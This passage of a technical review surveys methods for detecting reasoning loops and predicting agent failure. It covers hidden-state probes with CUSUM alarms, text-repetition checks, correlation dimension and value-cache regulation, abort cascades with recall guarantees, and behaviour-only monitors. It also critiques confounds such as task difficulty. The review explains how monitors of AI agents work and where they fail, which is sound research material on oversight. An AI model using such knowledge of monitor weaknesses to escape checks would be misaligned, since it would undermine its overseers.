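To turn the early signs into an alarm, Duan and colleagues use a linear probe to give each sentence's average hidden state a score x(i). They trained the probe to distinguish loops already under way from normal reasoning. A single high score may be an accident, so they add up the scores with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a standard method for detecting a change in a series:

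S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r).

The reference value r is the average score in normal solutions. The sum S grows when scores stay above r, shrinks when they fall below it, and never goes below zero. The alarm goes off when S has been above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose r is 0.2, the threshold is 2, and S has to stay above it for two sentences in a row.

| Sentence | Score x(i) | x(i) − r | Sum S(i) | Above 2? |
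|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | no |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | no |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | yes |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.4 | yes, alarm |

Waiting for a second sentence delays this alarm by one sentence but filters out brief spikes. For example, a score of 2.5 followed by −1 would give sums of 2.3 and 1.1, which would not trigger the alarm.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on statement loops with greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal solutions per model. The sum had to stay above the threshold for three to five sentences, depending on the model. The lead is the average number of tokens between the alarm and the first repetition, counting only loops where the alarm came first.

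| Model | Loops caught in advance | False positive rate | Lead in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 1,872 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 28% | 1,865 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 |
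| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 26% | 1,456 |

Without the wait, the alarm caught 72 to 86 percent of loops but also went off in 40 to 62 percent of normal solutions.

The false positive rates are surprisingly high given how Duan and colleagues set the threshold. They took the highest sum from 50 normal solutions and multiplied it by at least 1.2. If the normal solutions in the test had resembled those 50, at most about 2 percent should have crossed the threshold. Solution length may explain part of the gap. Since r equals the average normal score, the sum does not tend to fall during normal reasoning, and random variation pushes it higher as a solution gets longer. A reference value between the normal average and the average before a loop would avoid this.

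The detection rates may also overstate the probe's performance. An alarm that goes off by chance early in a solution counts as a success if a loop follows, and its long lead time raises the average. Duan and colleagues do not describe matching looping and normal solutions by task or length, so the probe could score higher by recognizing the kinds of puzzle that cause loops.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect uncontrolled reasoning from the trend in attention to the generated text, a comparison of attention to words that appear in both the prompt and the output, and the number of tokens written so far. On questions with a missing premise, it put the probability of uncontrolled reasoning at one half or higher after 450 tokens on average, about 4,000 tokens before the loops began. But its training examples of uncontrolled reasoning came from attack prompts, while those of normal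 reasoning came from standard exam questions. When one kind of attack produced no loops in GLM-4.7-Flash, the classifier still labeled every response as excessive reflection, so it may have been detecting the type of prompt rather than an approaching loop.

### Loops under way

After a loop has begun, the hidden states separate it from normal reasoning almost perfectly. For statement loops, the linear probes of Duan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.994 or higher in all twelve models. One can compare this roughly with the early alarm, whose two error rates correspond to a single point on the curve that AUROC summarizes. With straight lines from that point to the ends of the curve,

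AUROC = (1 + detection rate − false positive rate) / 2,

which gives 0.67 to 0.75 for the eight models in the table. The comparison is loose because the probes classify individual states and the alarm classifies whole solutions, but the gap is large.

Xie and colleagues built a practical system for late detection, Word Salad Chopper, which feeds the hidden state of the blank line at the end of each paragraph to a linear classifier. To label the training data, they compared paragraphs with a small text-embedding model and marked a paragraph as a repeat if its similarity to any of the previous hundred was at least 0.99. They then labeled everything after the start of a loop as repetition, even if some later paragraphs were new.

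The system acts after two flagged paragraphs in a row, or five if they are very short. It deletes the last of these paragraphs, adds a sentence in the model's voice about focusing on the core problem, and lets the model continue for a limited number of tokens. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark and temperature | AUROC | Reduction in length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
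|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0 | 0.986 | 25% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K, 0.6 | 0.962 | 3% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| MATH-500, 0 | 0.960 | 31% | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500, 0.6 | 0.953 | 11% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 0 | 0.979 | 54% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 0.6 | 0.970 | 14% | 43.4% | 43.4% |

Most of the savings come from greedy decoding, which few people would use with these models. At a temperature of 0.6, which is closer to normal use, answers became 3 to 14 percent shorter on these three benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, the 2025 AIME competition, the AUROC at 0.6 was only 0.80. Inaccurate labels may partly explain this, since only 14 percent of the paragraphs after the labeled start of a loop on that benchmark were actual repeats.

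The classifier adds at most 0.4 percent to the running time, but it does not give early warning of a loop. In one MATH-500 solution, the model mentioned the same confusing sum in paragraphs 209, 255 and 430. The classifier's score was close to zero for the first two and reached 1 only at the third. The result shows only that a classifier can detect repetition from the hidden state, although Xie and colleagues describe the model as "self-aware" of its loops.

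### A plain check for repeated text

The obvious alternative to monitoring hidden states is a program that compares the latest text with earlier text. The rule that Pipis and colleagues use to define a loop would work as a detector, and a live system could act after fewer than the 20 copies it requires. For agents, *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the tool call, its arguments and the result all match those of an earlier step. In its example, an agent searches for the nearest unvisited server three times without marking it as visited, and gets the same coordinates each time. This rule is exact and takes little compute, but it would also flag an agent that was sensibly waiting for a file to appear by repeatedly checking for it.

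Xie and colleagues reject text checks because loops often vary in wording, and because comparing every paragraph with all earlier ones becomes slow in long answers. The second objection is weak because, when labeling loops, they compare each paragraph with at most a hundred others, so the computation per paragraph stops growing. They also did not measure how many of their loops a plain text check would catch. It might catch most of them, since their labels require a similarity of 0.99.

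A model can loop without repeating a line exactly, for example by working through endless cases (k = 1, k = 2 and so on). A probe may detect such loops better than a search for repeated text. *Speculative Probing* (2026) tested probes on reasoning that another language model had judged to be repetitive without making progress. With equal numbers of repetitive and normal examples, accuracy was 87 to 91.5 percent for Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The last token's hidden state was usually enough, and more elaborate probes that read the whole trace were only slightly more accurate.

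Penalizing repeated tokens during generation is also simple, but it can damage the reasoning. In tests by Xie and colleagues, a penalty that grows with the number of occurrences cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8 to 43.8 percent. Mathematical reasoning requires reusing the same symbols, and the penalty suppresses this reuse as well as loops. A milder penalty, which is the same however often a token has appeared, lowered accuracy by only one point.

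### Correlation dimension

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, try to measure exact and inexact repetition with a single number. They treat a text as a path x(1), x(2), … and ask how many of its points lie close together. Let C(ε) be the share of all pairs of points that are less than a distance ε apart. The correlation dimension d is the exponent in

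C(ε) ∝ ε^d,

which they estimate from the slope of log C(ε) against log ε. If 2 percent of pairs are within a distance of 1 and 16 percent within a distance of 2, the dimension is log(16/2) / log 2 = 3. Points spread evenly along a line give a dimension of 1, and points spread over a flat surface give 2.

An exact loop makes the dimension fall towards zero. If the path keeps returning to the same ten points, a tenth of all pairs are almost zero distance apart, and slightly increasing ε adds no new pairs. A text that repeats a template with one word changed should also have a lower dimension than normal text, because the path keeps passing close to its earlier course.

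Du and Tanaka-Ishii build the points on this path from the log-probabilities of every possible next token, not from hidden states. They add up these log-probabilities in 10,000 groups to save computation. Correlation dimension therefore measures the output, as entropy does, and a comparison of detectors should count it among the baselines that don't use hidden states. It still requires the full list of probabilities, which most commercial services do not provide.

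In one example text, the dimension stayed stable during normal writing and dropped sharply when the text collapsed into repetition. Entropy had fluctuated well before that, and the share of distinct word pairs fell only once the repetition was obvious. Du and Tanaka-Ishii did not measure across many texts how far in advance the dimension falls, so its value as an early alarm is unknown.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii's more informative experiment tested whether the collapse in entropy at the start of a loop causes the loop. They adjusted the temperature at every step to hold the next-token entropy constant. Qwen3-4B-Base still fell into loops when the entropy was low enough. At 2 nats, exact loops were less common, but the dimension still declined. Text can therefore become repetitive without a fall in entropy, and a monitor that detects only falls in entropy would miss such cases.

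### Reinforced Mode Regulation

Du and Tanaka-Ishii then tried to prevent the collapse by changing the model's internal state. Attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. The key determines how much attention the token receives, and the value is the information the token passes on. Their method, Reinforced Mode Regulation, weakens certain patterns in the stored values (the value cache) and leaves the keys unchanged.

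The patterns it weakens are those that persist from token to token. For a direction u in the space of values, the persistence λ is roughly the correlation between one token's value and the next along u. It is near 1 if the component along u changes slowly and near 0 if it varies independently. The method finds up to eight of the most persistent directions and shrinks the values along any with λ above 0.8. For one token and one such direction, the change is

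v → v − η g (v · u) u,

where η is 0.7 and g is close to 1 for the newest token and smaller for older ones. If v is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the newest token's value becomes about (0.9, 4). For a token 100 steps back, it becomes about (1.7, 4). The component that varies normally stays at 4.

In the main test, Qwen3-4B-Base continued an encyclopedia article on the philosopher Heidegger for 1,000 tokens. A continuation counted as "non-collapsed" if its correlation dimension stayed above 8.

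| Setting | Non-collapsed, ordinary decoding | Non-collapsed, with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 8% | 56% |
| Entropy held at 1 nat | 5% | 33% |

Weakening random directions by the same amount helped less, so persistence seems to identify relevant directions. In further tests on 60 articles, the dimension usually stayed higher with the method than without it.

The percentages assume that the dimension is a good measure of collapse, which is partly what the theory has to establish. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found that exact loops became more common under ordinary decoding as the dimension fell, but their main comparison with the regulated model uses only the dimension. They also had language models grade the texts that had not collapsed, and the scores with and without regulation were statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that the method does little harm. But GPT-5-mini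 gave both groups only 2 to 3 points out of 10 for adding new information, a range that the grading instructions reserve for loops and other breakdowns. A dimension above 8 therefore does not guarantee that a text keeps adding new information. They have not yet tested the method on reasoning problems, where a persistent direction might carry a fact that the model needs.

### What earlier warning is worth

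Predicting a loop before it starts saves little more computation than detecting it soon afterwards. Suppose a model with a 32,000-token limit begins repeating a 100-token paragraph at token 8,000. A text check that stops the model after three copies does so at token 8,300 and saves 23,700 tokens. A CUSUM alarm that stops it 1,600 tokens before the loop, at token 6,400, saves 25,600. The text check saves 93 percent as many tokens and doesn't need access to hidden states.

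An early alarm could be more useful if it made it easier to get the model out of a loop. Duan and colleagues tested this by telling models to conclude and give an answer, either at the early alarm or after three repetitions, and measuring how often they finished their reasoning within 4,000 more tokens. In all eight models, this rate was 2 to 8 percentage points higher with the early instruction than with the later one. With 50 loops per model, that amounts to 19 more finished solutions out of 400. Duan and colleagues did not report how many of the answers were correct.

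The drawback is that false alarms would interrupt about three in ten normal solutions. How much harm they do depends on the response. Xie and colleagues found that cutting off reasoning at the flagged point lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 89.8 to 78.2 percent, but letting the model continue after the cut brought accuracy back to 89.7 percent. Telling the model to answer immediately is therefore a poor response to an uncertain alarm. The alarm could instead lower the number of copies that the text check requires, so that a false alarm would have almost no effect unless the model also began to repeat itself.

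## Predicting when an agent will fail

An agent can waste far more computation than a looping answer, because it may keep calling tools for dozens of steps on a task it will never complete. An episode, or run, begins with a task. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a file edit, and the software adds the result to the context. The episode ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

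Early errors spread because every later step builds on earlier results. Suppose an agent has to change a flight booking and looks up the wrong customer. Every later call returns valid data about that customer, so no error appears in the log, and the agent may change the wrong booking. In coding agents, the decisive error came at a median of 7 steps, according to *Failure as a Process* (2026), while visible signs of failure often appeared much later. Agents rarely catch such errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents on programs that grow in stages, and in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed it.

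### The abort cascade

*Doomed from the Start* tests a method for stopping failing episodes within the first few rounds. The experiments use two simulated environments: TextCraft, where the agent makes an item by following recipes, and WebShop, where it buys a product that matches a request. Three small models ran for 800 episodes in each environment. After each of the first six rounds, a logistic regression probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action and estimates the probability that the episode will eventually fail. If the estimate is above that round's threshold, the system aborts the episode. Each check is called a gate, and the series of checks is called a cascade.

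The most harmful mistake is to abort an episode that would have succeeded. The researchers therefore control recall, which here means the share of eventually successful episodes that survive all the gates. Controlling each gate separately is not enough, because different gates can stop different episodes. Suppose 100 episodes would succeed and each of two gates, applied to all of them, would stop two. Then 98 survive if both gates stop the same two episodes, but only 96 survive if they stop different ones. With six such gates, the number could fall to 88.

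The method therefore chooses all the thresholds together. It gives each gate a recall target between 85 and 100 percent and sets the gate's threshold to meet that target with 95 percent confidence. It then simulates all 46,656 combinations of targets on a separate set of tasks. It picks the combination that saves the most tokens among those whose overall recall is at least two percentage points above the desired level. If no combination meets this requirement, the system does not abort any runs.

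The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved at three levels of recall. The first column of results gives the savings from the best single gate for comparison.

| Environment and model | One gate, 90% recall | Cascade, 90% | Cascade, 95% | Cascade, 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 | 31.6 |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3 1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
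| WebShop, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 26.4 |

These percentages do not account for the lost successes. At 90 percent recall, the best cascade uses 39.8 percent of the tokens to get 90 percent of the successes, so tokens per success fall by 56 percent. For Llama on WebShop, they fall by only 16 percent.

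Savings were smaller in ALFWorld, a simulated household. At 95 percent recall, the cascade saved 10.7 percent of tokens with Qwen2.5 7B and 2.4 percent with Qwen3 1.7B. The smaller model succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, too few to justify strict thresholds.

The researchers also replaced the probe with a classifier that used only token probabilities, length and the number of error messages. At 95 percent recall, this classifier saved 9.9 percent of tokens for Qwen3 on WebShop, compared with 41.6 percent for the probe. For Qwen2.5 on TextCraft, the figures were 24.8 and 42.2 percent. Adding these features to the probe did not improve it.

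### How many successes a guarantee requires

The two-point margin is a precaution, not a guarantee. To get a guarantee, an operator has to fix the thresholds and test them once on new episodes. If the true recall is ρ, the chance that all n successful test episodes survive is ρⁿ. Such a perfect result supports a claim of at least ρ, with 95 percent confidence, only if ρⁿ is at most 0.05. The test therefore needs

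n ≥ log(0.05) / log(ρ)

successful episodes. That is 59 for a recall of 95 percent, 149 for 98 percent and 299 for 99 percent, however good the probe is.

These are minimums, because they assume that the gates stop no successful episode during the test. If they stop one, the requirement for 98 percent rises from 149 to 236 successful episodes. Failed episodes don't count towards the total, so at Qwen3's success rate in ALFWorld, collecting 149 successes would take about 670 attempts. The guarantee applies only to tasks like those in the test, so a different kind of task requires new labeled episodes.

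### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe can predict failure well without detecting anything wrong with the current run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* illustrates this with two programming tasks from the Django project. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved the easier one nine times and the harder one once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt at the easier task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder task 0.9. Its AUROC over all 20 runs would be 0.90, but within either task it would be 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score.

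Benchmarks with many tasks make the problem worse. If w is the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same task and model, then

pooled AUROC = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC between tasks).

In the study's main datasets, w was at most 0.0007, so even increasing the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

The table shows both scores for 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. The behavioral predictor uses features such as message length, errors and repetition. In the last row, the prediction for each run is the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at that task.

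| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Behavior after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behavior after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Behavior after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of other attempts | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Early in a run, hidden states were close to chance at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. The researchers used runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), in which two open models attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times each. They trained linear probes on four layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. The average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. For Laguna, the data made a value above about 0.55 unlikely. The hidden states did contain information about the task, since the probes could identify the software repository almost perfectly.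 When all tasks were pooled, three measures of length had AUROCs 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best Laguna probe, but they were also at chance within tasks.

The signal within tasks was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. Among runs that reached ten turns, the behavioral predictor's score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In a comparison of 17 models, the score was 0.832 for the weakest but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. A monitor that works on small models may therefore fail on the models people deploy.

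### How far the objection applies to the abort study

The abort study split its data by task, so the probe never saw a test task during training. This prevents the probe from memorizing which tasks fail, but it can still learn what hard tasks have in common, such as a long recipe in TextCraft. In the Django example, a probe that recognized only task difficulty could abort every run of the second, harder task, which would keep nine of the ten successes and stop nine of the ten failures. If all runs used the same number of tokens, this would save about half the tokens at 90 percent recall without using any information about an individual run. However, the agent would never solve the harder task.

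The abort study gives mixed evidence on whether the probe detects more than task difficulty. For Qwen2.5 on TextCraft, where the savings were largest, the AUROC was already 0.86 after the first round. Attempts at the same task have had little chance to diverge by then, so task difficulty is a likely explanation. For Qwen3 on WebShop, the probe was only slightly better than chance after the first round but accurate by the third. The request does not change between rounds, so the improvement suggests that the probe also detects something about the run. But the first search results may reveal that a request is hard to satisfy. The study has eight attempts per task on TextCraft and four on WebShop, enough to calculate an AUROC within tasks, but the researchers did not report one. They also did not test a predictor that reads only the task description.

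Recognizing hard tasks during a run does save tokens, but an operator can use that knowledge better before the run starts. In a replay of recorded runs by Qwen3.6-35B with a budget of 2 million tokens, attempting tasks in rotation solved 53, while choosing them by estimated chance of success per token solved 162. On the Laguna runs, adding a monitor that aborted runs after five turns did not improve on this kind of choice. In simulations, a monitor helped only when its AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. These figures assume that the system can switch tasks at any time and knows each task's average token use. The trade-off is different for an operator who must attempt every task.

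Interrupting an agent with a warning instead of aborting it also has limits. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect predictions would raise success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because a mid-run correction can derail the agent.

### Similar states across repeated runs

Repeated runs can also show whether an agent behaves consistently. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each, using a search tool. For each question, they took the last token's hidden state at step 4 of every run and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. They call high similarity "representational commitment". Unlike settling, which describes a single path, this measure compares separate runs.

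They compared this similarity with how much the number of steps varied across each question's finished runs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The correlation was −0.35, so questions with more similar states at step 4 tended to have runs closer in length. The correlation was −0.65 for Qwen2.5 72B at the layer where it was strongest, and −0.83 for Llama on 50 questions from another benchmark.

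Much of this association arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and behave similarly. Overlap in the wording of the retrieved text predicted uniform runs better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The correlation also varied with difficulty, from −0.57 on easy questions to −0.02 on hard ones.

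Similarity also does not indicate whether an answer is right. It averaged 0.903 for questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for questions on which it mostly repeated the same wrong answer, a difference that was not significant. A consistent error looks as stable as a correct answer, which is also why semantic entropy misses errors that appear in every sample.

Mehta and Datta then built a monitor that predicts from three partial runs whether an agent's behavior will vary. Its mean AUROC was 0.81 (95 percent confidence interval 0.68 to 0.94). With ten runs it reached 0.97, the same figure they report for separating the most variable fifth of the questions from the least variable fifth. The same ten-run feature reached only 0.73 when they split all the questions in half. The three-run result therefore probably also excludes the questions in the middle, which are the hardest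 to classify.

They also tested whether a prompt could make the agent more consistent. At step 3, they told it to commit to a strategy and not start over. For comparison, they used a filler message of the same length that told it to continue as normal.

| Condition | Variation in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler message | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

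Variation was 28 percent lower with the instruction than with the filler, partly because the filler made the agent less consistent. It was 15 percent lower than with the standard agent, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction did not improve accuracy, and an agent that follows it may stick to a wrong interpretation.

### Curvature and variance across dialogue turns

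Mehta and Datta's method needs several runs of the same task, while *Geometry of Divergence* computes its signals from a single conversation. It records the hidden state at the end of each user message, before the agent acts. The first signal, temporal curvature, is the cosine of the angle between successive changes in this state, so a lower value means a sharper turn.

The second signal, the variance slope, shows whether the states spread out over the conversation. After each turn, the researchers compute the variance of all the states so far, then fit a straight line through these values. For example, the one-dimensional states 0, 2 and 4 have a variance of 2 after the second state and 4 after the third, so the slope is +2. For the states 0, 2 and 1, the variance falls from 2 to 1, so the slope is −1.

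The tests covered mathematics, coding, and customer service for an airline and a retailer. In all six combinations of task and model, failed conversations had lower average curvature, by 0.03 to 0.15, and lower variance slopes, though the difference in slope was not significant in the two airline cases. Failed conversations were also longer. The researchers argue that taking one state per turn removes the effect of length, but it removes only part of the effect. It makes turn 5 of one conversation comparable with turn 5 of another, but the curvature averages still include late turns that shorter conversations never reach.

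The researchers then used the signals to decide when two Qwen3 models should reason at length before acting. The table shows results averaged over the two models and the two customer-service tasks. Under every policy except "never", the models also reason at length on the first two turns.

| When the model reasons at length | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
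| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| Always | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| When the variance slope is high | 38.1% | 94,800 |
| When the curvature value is low | 39.4% | 91,900 |

The researchers report a rise from 24.1 to 39.6 percent when they compare the better signal in each setting with a model that never reasons at length. Compared with a model that always reasons at length, the curvature rule adds about 4 points and uses fewer tokens. This gain is useful, but the best threshold differed between settings, and the researchers found it by trying several values.

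The gain is also weak evidence that the signals detect approaching failure. The variance rule triggers on high slopes, although high slopes were typical of successful conversations. On the retail tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 39.7 percent with the curvature rule and 39.3 percent when it instead reasoned at length whenever a classifier predicted that the agent would look something up. The study does not test a rule that triggers equally often at random, so the benefit may come simply from reasoning at length on only some turns.

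### Decoding the failing step from a transcript

After a run fails, hidden states might help find the step that caused the failure. This task resembles locating an error in a single reasoning trace, but the transcript contains tool results and often messages from several agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used small open models to read transcripts of failed runs and recorded the hidden state at the end of each step. A linear probe, trained on transcripts with the responsible step labeled, scored every step and picked the one with the highest score.

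For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe found the exact failing step in 47.6 percent of short transcripts, which averaged 9 steps, and in 28.6 percent of long ones, which averaged 29. The best of three ways of asking the same model for the step found it in 14.3 percent of the short transcripts and 7.1 percent of the long ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden states contain information about the failing step that the model does not report. But the probe had an advantage because it was trained on labeled examples and the prompted model was not. The probe may also have learned where in a transcript failures usually occur, and Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with a rule based on position alone. In reasoning traces, such a rule did about as well as most probes.

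Larger models did better than the best probes when asked directly. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4 percent of the short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 percent of the long ones. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so each lead is a difference of three transcripts.

The hidden states in this study came from models that read the transcript, not from the agents that had failed. Yeh and colleagues compared the two sources directly and found that their detector worked almost as well with hidden states from a different model that read the agent's output as with the agent's own. This makes it possible to monitor agents whose weights are secret. It also suggests that most of the useful information was in the text.

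### Monitors that read only behavior

If the information is in the text, a monitor may not need hidden states. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* tests two sets of observable features on agents that use websites. One set has 31 features computed from the log, such as repeated actions, loops and errors. The other has 18 features based on asking the agent ten times at each step what it intends to do, which action it would take and what it expects to happen. The more these answers disagree, the higher the estimated risk.

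The log features had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.85 across five models and two benchmarks. A method based on token probabilities scored between 0.63 and 0.86 on the four models that provide them. The repeated questions improved the results on one benchmark but not consistently on the other. As a stopping rule, the best version caught about 44 percent of failures on each benchmark when allowed to stop 20 percent of successful runs, and about 23 percent when allowed to stop 5 percent.

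Marking only the steps from the first uncorrected error onwards as failing reduced the share of successful runs stopped early from about 90 to 28 percent, at an alarm threshold of 0.5. Some of this drop occurs because the new labels mark fewer steps as failing, which lowers all the risk estimates. A comparison at equal detection rates would show how much the labels themselves help.

Behavioral signs can also reflect task difficulty rather than failure, or appear too late to be useful. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) identifies repeated searching as the clearest sign of failure in coding agents, but cautions that many such patterns become more common as tasks get harder. In *Strained Coherence* (2026), a warning sign in the agent's written reasoning first appeared at a median of 84 percent of the way through failed runs, when stopping would save little computation.

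Even a weak monitor can pay for itself if it is cheap. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models to read an agent's last three steps and predict failure. Let g be the share of the agent's running cost that early stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. The cost per solved task then changes by the factor

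(1 − g + m) / (1 − r),

so the monitor saves money only if g is greater than m + r.

On 425 coding tasks attempted by GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 5 percent of the runs that would have failed and 1 percent of those that would have succeeded, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5 percent. Its AUROC was only 0.62 when Liang and colleagues compared runs with similar spending. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.63 as the monitor but cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the agent.

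The same threshold gave very different results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it stopped 27.8 percent of the successful runs. The cost per solved task still fell by 24.2 percent, because stopping avoided almost half of the running cost. An operator who needs to solve as many tasks as possible would regard the loss of those successful runs as a failure of the monitor. The study has only one run per task for each agent, so it cannot show how much of the prediction comes from recognizing hard tasks.

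In the abort study, hidden states predicted failure better than behavior did, but the behavioral classifier used only a few simple features. The web-agent study used far richer behavioral features but compared them with token probabilities, not a hidden-state probe. A fair comparison would run each task several times, give a probe and a strong text monitor the same early steps, and score how well each distinguishes failed from successful runs of the same task.

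## Whether the hidden state causes the failure

If the hidden state that a monitor reads also causes the failure, changing that state might prevent it. In one sense hidden states cause every output, because the model computes each token from them. But changing the part of the state that a probe reads may not repair the answer.

### Why prediction does not imply control

As with agents, a probe may mainly detect how hard the task is. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and it distinguished right from wrong solutions across different math problems with an AUROC of 0.95. When they used the probe to choose among twelve solutions to the same problem, accuracy was only 62 percent, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for a majority vote. Much of the signal therefore probably reflects which problems are hard, and removing it from the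 hidden state would not make a problem easier.

A probe can also detect a real error that does no harm. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected errors inserted into the context with an AUROC above 0.98 but did not predict whether those errors would reach the final answer.

Even when the state contains the harmful error, the direction that best detects the error may work poorly for correcting it. In the earlier example with true answers at (n, n) and false ones at (n + 1, n), the best probe's weights point along (1, −1), but turning a false state into a true one requires a change of (−1, 0). Moving the state against the probe's weights would also change the second number, which was already correct.

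Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this difference in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions ranging from the best probe to the difference between the two class averages, setting the strengths so that each disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, pushing along the best probe direction shifted the model's preference towards true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as pushing along the difference between averages.

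### Activation patching and steering

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and lets the second run continue. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the model first reads "The Louvre is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. The model then reads "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter replaces some of its activations with the saved ones. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activations carry information about the landmark.

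Copying a state from a successful run into a failed one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore success. Copying the failed run's state into the successful one tests whether the successful run's original state was necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a correct answer requires two components, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but when both are corrupted, repairing only one does not restore it. If either component is enough by itself, repairing one restores the answer, but corrupting only one does not break it.

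Steering adds a chosen vector v to the hidden state:

h′ = h + a v,

where a sets the strength. The vector is usually the same for every input, for example the difference between the average states of true and false answers. Steering therefore tests whether a general tendency can be pushed up or down. Experiments need a random vector as a control, because any sufficiently strong push can flip an answer that was nearly tied.

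Pushing the hidden state along one direction can change the output even if the model does not normally use that direction to produce it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a direction may combine a part that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on later layers with an unrelated part that affects the output but does not normally carry that information.

### Trajectory commitment

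*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) used patching to test whether it is harder to move a model away from a false answer than from a true one. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and a keyword search classified the completions. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and at least two false completions. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct answer, "Naypyidaw", three times and with a false answer, such as "Yangon", 17 times.

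Runs that end in a false answer start from the same hidden state as runs that end in a correct one, since the input is identical. They separate when random sampling picks a different token, usually the first, and the model then tends to continue in line with it. Akarlar calls this an early commitment to a trajectory. Because the runs share a starting state, a probe applied before the first token can at best estimate how often a prompt leads to a false answer. It can't predict which runs will produce one.

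For the patching experiment, Akarlar used eight of the 27 prompts, with three trials each. He replaced the last token's state at one layer, just after the first generated token. At the best layer for each direction, a state from a false run corrupted 87.5 percent of correct runs, while a state from a correct run repaired 33.3 percent of false ones. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5 percent for corruption and 16.0 percent for repair. The table shows the controls for repair.

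| State copied into a false run | Correct afterwards | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| From a correct run of the same prompt | 33.3% | 24 |
| From a correct run of a different prompt | 12.5% | 48 |
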